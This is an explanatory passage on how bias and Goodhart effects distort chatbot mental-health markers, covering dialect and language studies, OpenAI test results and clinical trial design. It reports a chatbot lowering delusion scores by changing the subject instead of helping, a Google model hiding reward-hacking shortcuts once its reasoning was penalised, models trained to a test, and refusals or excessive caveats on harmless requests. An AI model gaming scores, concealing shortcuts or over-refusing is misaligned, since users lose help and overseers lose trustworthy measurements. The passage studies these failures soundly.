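Rai and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that depression may not show in the language of Black people at all. In a letter about the study, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) replies that the setting may explain the lack of markers. Facebook posts are very public, and many people consider it taboo to disclose mental illness. Black people who face racism may have more reason to keep such disclosures for private settings. De Freitas suggests that people may be more open with chatbots, which seem less judgemental.

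The letter also criticises BERT, the language model that Rai and colleagues used in a second version of their models. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, whereas newer language models were trained on far more everyday writing, perhaps including more by Black writers. This criticism doesn't apply to the word counts, which failed without using BERT.

The researchers' comments are close to De Freitas's position. In their paper, they ask whether the results apply beyond social media and suggest that untested markers, such as tone of voice, might work better. In Otto's (2024) report on the study for Penn Medicine, Rai gives two possible reasons for the results, too little data and perceived stigma on social media. Guntuku, the project's senior researcher, told Penn LDI that the reason is unknown and could be how people use social media or how much they disclose there.

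If De Freitas is right, the markers should reappear in private conversations. *Language, Speech, and Facial Expression Features for Artificial Intelligence–Based Detection*, a review of reviews, reports that the meta-analysis of I-words found the link equally in public and private language. I-words were also associated with psychiatric symptoms in the private chats studied in *Linguistic Variables and Gender Differences Within a Messenger-Based Psychosocial Chat Counseling Service*. But neither result compares Black and White people, so the prediction remains untested for pronouns.

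*Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection* (Junias, Kini and Chaspari, 2025) comes closer to a test because it uses a newer model, GPT-4o-mini, and transcripts of interviews designed to help diagnose psychological distress. GPT-4o-mini detected depression better overall than a trained classifier, but differences between racial groups persisted.

The size of those differences is very uncertain. Compared with White participants, the classifier's sensitivity was about 25 percentage points lower for African American participants and 71 points lower for Hispanic participants. But the data included only nine depressed African American participants and three depressed Hispanic participants, so classifying one person differently would change sensitivity by 11 points in the first group and 33 in the second.

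Junias and colleagues also tried to reduce the gaps by changing GPT-4o-mini's instructions. One version listed cues to look for, starting with first-person singular pronouns, the marker that failed for Black Facebook users. Another added an instruction to treat people equally regardless of race. Neither version effectively reduced the racial gaps. Telling the model to treat everyone equally can't fix a cue that means different things in different groups, because the model will apply the same cue to everyone.

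### African American English and false anger

Race and dialect are different. Many Black Americans don't use African American English, or use it only with some people, and speakers from other groups have adopted parts of it. The dialect has its own grammatical rules. For example, "be" in "I be out every Friday" marks a habit, and "is" can be left out, as in "She a nurse".

Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested how well models recognise emotions in this dialect. They collected 2.7 million tweets posted in the Los Angeles area between 2010 and 2014 and scored each for how many features of the dialect it contained. Tweets from neighbourhoods with more African American residents scored higher (correlation of 0.68), which suggests the measure works reasonably well, though it can't establish who wrote a given tweet.

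People then labelled the emotions in 875 tweets, half of them high in dialect features. For those, the researchers used only the labels of three African American annotators who speak the dialect. Outsiders can misread tone. White readers, for example, may hear "You're a fool" as an insult when it is friendly teasing.

SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, wrongly found anger in 60% of the African American English tweets that contained none, compared with 25% for general American English. GPT-based raters also made this error more than twice as often on African American English, so the problem isn't confined to older classifiers.

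Using different annotators for the two kinds of tweet does not seem to explain the gap. The dialect speakers generally marked more anger than the outsiders did, which should have reduced false alarms for their dialect. Swearing explains part of the problem, because it influenced the models and the outside annotators more than it influenced the dialect speakers, who were presumably better at recognising when it was casual.

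Anger is not a psychiatric state, but irritability is one of the mood changes that can define mania, and safety teams also look for violent thoughts. The rater Moore and colleagues used raised many false alarms about violence. A rater that misclassifies casual swearing as anger could raise them even more often for speakers of African American English.

A drawback of testing on real tweets is that tweets in the dialect may differ from others in subject as well as grammar. Some researchers instead have a machine rewrite the same text in another dialect. This keeps the subject constant, but the result may not match how anyone writes, and the rewriting can change the meaning.

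In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used machine-translated and human-written texts to test reward models, which score a chatbot's possible replies during training according to what people are likely to prefer. On average, the models were 4% less accurate at matching human preferences for African American English than for mainstream White English. They often scored texts in the dialect lower and favoured replies in mainstream English even when the prompt was in the dialect.

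None of these studies tested a measure of suicidal thoughts or delusions. Researchers could test one by asking speakers of the dialect to write pairs of messages with the same meaning. "They be watching me through the site" means the watching happens regularly, so a delusion rater should score it like "They're always watching me through the site". If the scores differed consistently over hundreds of pairs, the rater would be responding to the dialect. Researchers would also need real messages from people whose state a clinician had assessed, because a rater could give both versions the same score and be wrong about both.

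### Distress or style in American counties

A higher score in one group isn't always an error, because people who live in poor areas or face discrimination may be more distressed. Mayor and Bietti (2023), in *Language use on Twitter reflects social structure and social disparities*, interpret word counts from about 30 million tweets in 1,069 US counties this way. They found more I-words, negative emotion words and swear words in counties with more deprivation and in counties with larger African American and Latino populations. I-words and negative emotion words were less common in counties with larger Asian populations.

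To check the markers, they tested whether tweets from late 2018 were related to how many days of poor health residents reported in 2019. Larger numbers in the table mean stronger links.

| | Share of African American residents | Area deprivation | Days of poor physical health | Days of poor mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-words | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Negative emotion words | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
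| Swear words | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.11 |

The last column is evidence that the counts reflect some real distress. But all three markers are more strongly linked to poor physical health than to poor mental health, so they may reflect general hardship rather than depression specifically.

Swear words are the least convincing marker. Of the three, they have the strongest link with the share of African American residents and the weakest with poor mental health, as one would expect if they mostly reflected how people talk. Sadness words also fit badly with the idea that the counts measure depression, because they were less common in counties with more African American residents.

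The I-word result has another possible explanation. Black participants in Rai and colleagues' study used more I-words whether or not they were depressed. If that holds on Twitter, a county with more Black residents would score higher even if its residents were no more depressed than people elsewhere.

Mayor and Bietti tested ethnicity and deprivation in separate models, so their results can't show how much of the link with ethnicity is due to deprivation. A more useful analysis would compare counties with the same rate of poor mental health. If the scores still rose with the share of Black residents, the markers would not be invariant. That comparison would still depend on the health survey, and Mayor and Bietti warn that ethnic minorities may underreport symptoms in surveys.

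### Pronouns in Chinese and Korean

Counting I-words is harder in languages where speakers often leave them out. In Chinese and Korean, someone can say the equivalent of "am tired" when it is clear who is tired.

*Detecting depression of Chinese microblog users via text analysis* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) compared 789 people's depression scores with a month of their posts on Weibo, a Chinese social media site. The word for "I" was among 30 features significantly linked to depression, but its link was no longer significant after correction for testing 117 features. The study's best prediction model didn't use the word either. Lyu and colleagues suggest that this may be because Chinese writers drop pronouns and sometimes use "I" to express closeness to the reader, which has little to do with self-focus.

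This is weaker evidence against the marker than it seems. With 789 people and 117 tests, a correlation had to reach about 0.125 to remain significant after correction for multiple testing. The average correlation in the meta-analysis of I-words was 0.13, so a Chinese effect of the same size would have had only about an even chance of passing. Other Chinese studies support the marker. In *What Are the Characteristics of User Texts and Behaviors*, users who showed signs of depression used more pronouns of all kinds in their posts, and Wang and colleagues' experiment found the I-word link in stories about sad events.

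Min, Yeum and colleagues (2025) recorded 304 interviews with 92 Korean patients with bipolar disorder for *Automated Speech Analysis for Screening and Monitoring Bipolar Depression*. Trained raters assessed how depressed the patients were, which is a better standard than a questionnaire. I-words had no significant link with the severity of depression. Min and colleagues suggest this could be because Korean speakers omit pronouns, or because everyone in the study already had a mood disorder.

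Translation can also distort word counts. The researchers had no Korean version of LIWC, so they machine-translated the transcripts into English and counted the English words. English sentences usually need a subject, so the software must often have inserted an "I" that the patient never said. The count of "I" therefore depends partly on the translation software, and the team didn't check the translations by hand. Words about death were less distorted by translation and had the strongest link with depression of any category. A company that translates chats before scoring them should expect translation to distort some markers more than others.

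### Beliefs that a community shares

Culture affects the definition of a delusion as well as its detection. The DSM's glossary excludes beliefs that other members of a person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith. The exception for common beliefs in Moore and colleagues' rule serves a similar purpose, though they don't quote the DSM's exclusion.

Suppose a user writes, "God spoke to me last night and told me to leave my job." In some churches, this is an ordinary way to describe a decision made after prayer. From someone who has never been religious and has barely slept for a week, it could be a sign of psychosis. A clinician can ask relatives or members of the person's church whether they find the statement strange, but a rater that sees only a few messages usually has no way to find out.

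An exclusion for "common" beliefs only partly solves this, because a belief can be common in one village or congregation and almost unknown elsewhere. A language model's training data may include little text by people who hold the belief, so the model may rate it as extremely implausible. DelusionScore has no such exclusion, and it rose on talk of astrology.

Excluding all religious talk would also be a mistake, because religious people can have delusions, often with religious content. One user in Moore and colleagues' study tried to create a church and wrote at length as a prophet who would unite figures from several religions. No established community shared this belief, so the cultural exclusion would not cover it, but a rater told to ignore religion might have missed it.

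Online communities make delusions harder to identify. If thousands of people in a forum agree that their chatbots are conscious, a new member who adopts the belief may have an overvalued idea rather than a delusion. A user who reached the same conclusion alone might type the same words, so a word-based marker could miss the difference.

Telling the rater about a user's background could help with these cases but could also introduce stereotypes. Junias and colleagues cite a study in which language models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for Black, unhoused and LGBTQIA+ people. It would be safer for the chatbot to ask whether people close to the user share the belief, and how they reacted to it. The answer would be useful whatever the user's background, though a user who is hiding the belief from their family might not answer honestly.

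### Gaps in the chatbot studies

Moore and colleagues can't tell from their data whether their rater works equally well for different groups. They excluded eight non-English logs and had demographic information for only four of their 19 participants. Many of the logs came without demographics through the Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI. *DelusionEval* drew on the same logs, so it has the same limitation.

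Tuck and colleagues showed in an experiment that I-words track depressive symptoms only in sad stories. They urge caution for a similar reason, since almost half of the students in the experiment weren't White and they didn't test whether the result differed by race.

Differences in error rates can also create false trends in a company's figures. Suppose group B from the first example grows from 10% to 30% of a chatbot's users. The overall apparent rate rises from 0.98% to 1.15%, an increase of 17%, though the true rate is still 0.5% in both groups. Publishing separate figures for each major language would make such shifts easier to spot, but readers would need separate error rates to tell whether the figures are comparable.

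Measuring those error rates requires large samples. To estimate sensitivity to within about ten percentage points, researchers need roughly 60 to 100 true cases from each group. If 0.5% of users are in the state, they would have to assess 12,000 to 20,000 randomly chosen users per group. Recruiting patients through clinics would be much cheaper, but groups differ in how often they receive care. Mayor and Bietti cite a study in which Black participants with depression were 61% less likely than White participants to report any treatment. A clinic sample would leave out many of the people most likely to use a chatbot before seeing a doctor, so researchers would need to recruit some participants elsewhere.

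## When the marker becomes the target

Unequal error rates can distort a company's figures even when nobody is trying to change those figures. If a company tries to lower its score on a marker, the easiest way to do so may also do nothing for the user.

A simple model treats the marker as a sum:

marker = state + topic and wording

Suppose a user believes the neighbours are poisoning the water, and the user's messages score 70 out of 100 on a delusion marker. The strength of the belief contributes 40 points, and the subject and phrasing contribute 30. One chatbot asks what else could explain the taste of the water, and the belief weakens slightly. Another changes the subject to recipes.

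| | State | Topic and wording | Marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| After asking about other explanations | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| After changing the subject | 40 | 5 | 45 |

A company that picks the chatbot with the lower marker will release the one that talks about recipes, even though the user believes in the poisoning as firmly as before.

A conversation's topic and wording are usually easier to change than a person's psychiatric state. A chatbot can change the subject in one reply, while a delusion can last for months even with treatment. If a company trains a model to produce conversations with low scores, the training will favour whatever replies lower the scores, even if the company doesn't intend to reward changes of topic or wording.

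### Goodhart's law and its variants

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The mental health examples in the table are hypothetical.

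| Variant | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing by an imperfect measure also selects for its errors | A company tests 100 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the fewest flagged users, which was partly lucky in who used it |
| Extremal | A relationship that holds in ordinary conditions fails at extreme values | Less talk of suicide usually means fewer suicidal users, but a chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide sees almost none, whoever uses it |
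| Causal | Someone changes the measure without changing the goal | A company makes its chatbot change the subject whenever a user mentions being watched |
| Adversarial | People with other aims respond to the measure | Users who dislike hotline messages stop typing the word "suicide" |

Regressional errors are unavoidable but can be mild. Suppose that, across the 100 versions, the marker and users' actual health both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5. The version with the best marker will be about 2.5 standard deviations better than average on the marker, but only about 1.25 better on health. The company gets half the improvement it thinks it has, which is still worth having.

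El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out when this pressure becomes harmful. They write the measure as the true goal plus a discrepancy, much like the sum above. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, the measure loses its value only very slowly as selection gets stricter. If extreme discrepancies are much more common than extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top-scoring options, so pushing further does harm. For such cases they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be, where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal:

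smallest safe share of options to keep = √(1/ρ² − 1)

A correlation of 0.9 would mean picking from about half of the options. Picking from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. Even the Columbia scale had a correlation of 0.80 with a questionnaire item on suicide.

Most of these results assume that the discrepancy between the marker and the goal is unrelated to the goal itself, which is doubtful for chatbots. A curt reply that makes a suicidal user stop mentioning suicide improves the marker but may leave the user more isolated. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the discrepancy and the goal are related, optimising the measure can, in the worst case, do unlimited damage to the goal. The proof shows that this is mathematically possible, but not that it will happen with any real chatbot.

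### Telling the chatbot the user's score

Shimgekar and colleagues tried to lower scores on DelusionScore, their forum-trained classifier, in simulated conversations. Before each reply, they gave the chatbot the score of the simulated user's latest message and instructed it to respond "accordingly", without explaining what the score measured or what a suitable response would be.

| Chatbot | Change in score per turn, normal instructions | Change per turn when told the score |
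|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.021 | −0.019 |
| Llama-8B | +0.018 | −0.019 |
| Qwen-8B | +0.020 | −0.017 |

The reversal is consistent, though without matching it is weaker for two of the chatbots (−0.012 for Llama-8B and −0.009 for Qwen-8B). In one set of runs with Qwen-8B, the average score fell from 0.72 to 0.54, still well above the comparison group's 0.37.

However, the same score guided the chatbot and measured whether the intervention had worked. The score would also have fallen if the chatbot had just steered every conversation to cooking, because some of the classifier's low-scoring examples came from r/Cooking.

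The published examples suggest that the chatbot did something more useful than that. In one, a user thinks a site's moderators are secretly talking about them and have patched the site to target them. With normal instructions, the chatbot calls this alarming and asks for other signs that the moderators are watching. When told the score, it replies that it can't confirm what the moderators intend, and offers to explain how moderation works or help the user find support. A reader can see without any score that the second reply is clearly better.

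It is much harder to tell whether the user's belief changed. Shimgekar and colleagues reran their conversation about the imaginary café with the score in the instructions. In the original run, the user said that the café feels remembered, which scored 0.78. In the rerun, the user says that it sometimes "almost feels like I'm remembering it", which scores 0.46. The hedging could indicate weaker conviction or only more cautious wording of the same idea. Later in the rerun, the user still thinks that the café "means something", and that message scores 0.36.

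By the end, the simulated user reports that the thought is less frequent and less strong. A clinician would welcome this from a patient. But the language model playing the user has no belief that an interviewer could check, and its report may just reflect the chatbot's repeated suggestion that the thought would fade with less attention.

The researchers also had two annotators label 100 conversations by whether the delusion-related language decreased. After the annotators settled their disagreements, their labels matched the type of instructions in 88 cases. The kappa of 0.775 measures this match, not how well the annotators agreed with each other. People can therefore see the change in language too, so the fall isn't just a quirk of the classifier. But the annotators, like the classifier, were judging language, and the paper doesn't mention hiding the chatbot's replies, which could have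 revealed the instructions to them.

Shimgekar and colleagues warn that a lower score isn't evidence of weaker beliefs. They also note that the score doesn't measure dependence on the chatbot or whether the chatbot discourages people from seeking help.

Two further comparisons would make the result more informative. The first is with a chatbot told to avoid endorsing unlikely beliefs but given no score, because a general warning might work just as well. The second is with people whose high scores are false alarms. The researchers report the intervention only for the delusion group, so it is unclear how it would affect, for example, a novelist whose fiction raises the score and leads the chatbot to question whether the characters are real.

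### OpenAI's guides for teaching and testing

OpenAI works on the chatbot's behaviour rather than on users' scores, which makes success easier to check. In October 2025, it described its "taxonomies", detailed guides to sensitive conversations and to good and bad replies. It uses them both to train its models and to track their performance.

OpenAI's automated tests compared the October version of GPT-5 with the August version. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), language models graded the replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 replies, but they compared the October version with the older GPT-4o. The fourth column of the table converts the automated scores into the percentage drop in failures. For example, when compliance rises from 27% to 92%, failures fall from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89%.

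| | August GPT-5, automated | October GPT-5, automated | Fall in automated failures | Fall in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 94% | 42% |

The two kinds of result aren't directly comparable, because the older model, the grader and the definition of a bad answer all differ. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that the original GPT-5, released in August, gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that figure and the clinicians' 39% measured the same thing, then for every 100 bad replies from GPT-4o, the August model would give 75 and the October model 61. The October update would then have removed only about 19% of the remaining bad replies. The figures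 probably come from different conversations and rules, so this only illustrates how much the choice of baseline matters.

OpenAI also built the automated tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so those models had low starting scores by design. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but in different places, would score better on those conversations. This may help explain why the automated and clinical results differ most for psychosis and emotional reliance, which the company had only just added to its standard tests.

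In their review, the clinicians preferred the new model in all three areas, which is evidence that the improvement was real. A model could learn to satisfy an automated grader by opening every reply with sympathy and ending with a hotline number, but a clinician might notice that the advice in between was useless.

But the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Corrected for chance, that is a kappa of about 0.42 to 0.54 if they rated half the replies undesirable, but only about 0.09 to 0.28 if they rated a fifth undesirable. OpenAI doesn't publish the proportion or say whether the reviewers knew which model wrote each reply. The reviewers came from a network of clinicians who also wrote ideal answers and advised on the company's approach, so they may share some of its assumptions about what a good reply looks like.

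### Results on later models

The automated scores soon became harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published 16 days after the first results, lists the same August model's emotional reliance score as 69% instead of 51%. This change alone would shrink the improvement between August and October from 47 percentage points to 30.

On the mental health test, the new GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88%, down from 94% for the October model, so its failure rate doubled. Early measurements on live conversations suggested a slight improvement, but with low statistical confidence. Fixed tests like this one use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, while live measurements include few serious cases.

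By March 2026, OpenAI had added tests in which a simulated user responds to the chatbot. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that earlier tests had become saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for further progress to show. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had criticised fixed tests for a different reason, that such tests can't show how a system changes the people using it. Simulated users partly address this criticism because their behaviour can change during the conversation.

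The new mental health test saturated almost immediately for the Instant models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) lists scores of 100%, 100% and 99.9% for three consecutive models. The models may have largely solved the problem, or the simulated users may have stopped finding the remaining weaknesses, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. For emotional reliance, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 96.3%, down from 99.5% for the previous model. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in live testing. It plans to investigate the disparities between the test scores and the live results.

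Tests by outsiders can help by revealing gaps that a company's own scores don't show. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions far less often than GPT-4o, which supports the claim of a large improvement. But it also failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, although it scored 97.7% on OpenAI's own self-harm test. Both results could be right, since a reply that does nothing to discourage self-harm may still comply with the company's policy.

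OpenAI also had GPT-5.4 answer a broad sample of real conversations and estimated that 99.9973% of its replies would comply with the mental health policy, compared with 99.9946% for GPT-5.2. The estimated number of violations therefore fell from 54 per million replies to 27. An automated grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 50,000 would account for 20 of those 27.

Wording has already inflated a health score in at least one documented case. HealthBench, a test that grades replies to health questions against checklists, can give long answers higher scores because they have more chances to satisfy the checklist. GPT-5.1 Instant originally beat GPT-5.3 Instant by 50.8 to 47.9, but both scored 49.6 after OpenAI adjusted for length. The inflation wasn't necessarily deliberate, but choosing a model by the original score would have meant choosing longer answers.

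### Two warnings from training

In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described what can happen when training acts on words. In one training run, a penalty meant to discourage a model from taking shortcuts mistakenly also covered the reasoning the model writes before answering. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

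Similarly, a company that penalises suicidal language could reduce that language without reducing the number of suicidal users. The analogy is limited because Google's penalty acted directly on the model that wrote the words, while a chatbot company can train only the chatbot, whose replies might then teach users what not to mention. That influence is probably weaker and slower, and some users would ignore it.

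*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) is closer to OpenAI's situation because it concerns a chatbot's own behaviour. Anthropic trained some older Claude models on cases resembling a test of how they behave in fictional dilemmas. These models scored better on that test but showed no such improvement in separate audits. Training models to advise people on ethical dilemmas did carry over to the fictional test, where it cut misbehaviour to about zero.

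A company that uses one guide to both teach and test its model runs the same risk. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are a good reason to look for a gap between test scores and wider behaviour, but they don't show that OpenAI's improvements are illusory. They didn't cover replies to people in distress, and OpenAI's clinicians and *DelusionEval* both found improvements outside the automated tests.

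### How users might change what they write

People sometimes disguise suicidal language. Social media users write "unalive" to get around moderation. OpenAI has argued in court that Adam Raine repeatedly hid his intentions from ChatGPT, though this is one party's account of one case. Large numbers of chatbot users may turn to euphemisms because safety systems respond to explicit words, but this is a prediction rather than a finding.

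If hotline messages led users to switch to euphemisms, a company's figures would improve even if just as many users were suicidal. Suppose 1,000 users are suicidal, of whom 900 say so explicitly and 100 use euphemisms. A detector that catches 80% of the first group and 20% of the second flags 740 people. If 300 of the explicit users switch to euphemisms, it flags 560 of the same 1,000 people, a drop of 24%.

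Users who feel lectured may also move to another chatbot or stop telling anyone about their suicidal thoughts, which would remove them from the company's weekly rate. A chatbot that people trust could have a higher rate because they tell it about suicidal thoughts they would otherwise have hidden. A team with a target for reducing suicidal messages would then have a reason to make the chatbot less inviting, or to stop it asking about suicide at all.

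Needless warnings are easier to document because they appear in the chatbot's replies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports refusals of harmless requests alongside safety scores. It finds that Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse such requests or add excessive or judgemental caveats. Publishing both measures makes it harder for a company to improve its safety score by treating every sensitive message as an emergency.

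Some evidence also suggests that extra caution need not make ordinary conversations worse. OpenAI's safety summaries improved safe responses by 39% in test cases where signs of suicide or self-harm risk were spread across several conversations. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. But everyday chats mostly involve people who would never receive a crisis message, so this result doesn't show how someone writing about grief or depression would react.

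### Safeguards and their limits

The simplest protection is to keep some tests out of training. OpenAI did this when testing Astra against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. Half of the prompts in its fixed tests came from an automated attacker that had not supplied any training data. A mental health test could use conversations collected after training ended, and clinicians who hadn't helped write the company's guides could decide what counts as a good reply.

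A hidden test doesn't stay independent forever. If a team tries 50 versions of a model and releases the one that does best on the hidden test, it has started to optimise for that test too. It therefore needs to replace the test conversations regularly and rerun older models on the new ones to keep the results comparable.

Clinical reviewers should also not know which model wrote a reply, or what score an automated grader gave it. They would still have to rely largely on selected conversations, because at the rate of 27 violations per million, a random sample of 100,000 replies would contain about three violations. A reviewer who thinks a reply is excellent also can't tell whether it helped the person who received it.

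To find out whether lowering a text marker also reduces symptoms, researchers have to follow users over time. They could recruit consenting users, some of them through clinics, and randomly assign them to two versions of a company's chatbot that both meet a basic safety standard. Interviewers who don't know which version each person uses would assess delusions with PSYRATS, or suicidal thoughts with the Columbia scale, at the start and some weeks later. If one version lowered the text marker but not the clinical ratings, the company would know it had mainly changed how people write.

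The study should also check whether the marker tracks the clinical ratings equally well for both versions of the chatbot, because a marker that was valid with the old version may fail with one designed to lower it.

With about 400 people in each group, such a trial would have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations on a symptom scale. To have the same chance of detecting a difference in suicide attempts, researchers would need about 22,000 people per group if 1% of participants attempted suicide during the study and the better chatbot prevented a quarter of these attempts. People who are most unwell may also be the least likely to join or to attend the second interview.

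Trials are also slow compared with the pace of releases. OpenAI deployed its October update to GPT-5 on 3 October 2025 and published the safety results for GPT-5.1 on 12 November. To finish even a three-month trial, the company would have to keep the older versions running for participants after everyone else had switched to newer ones.
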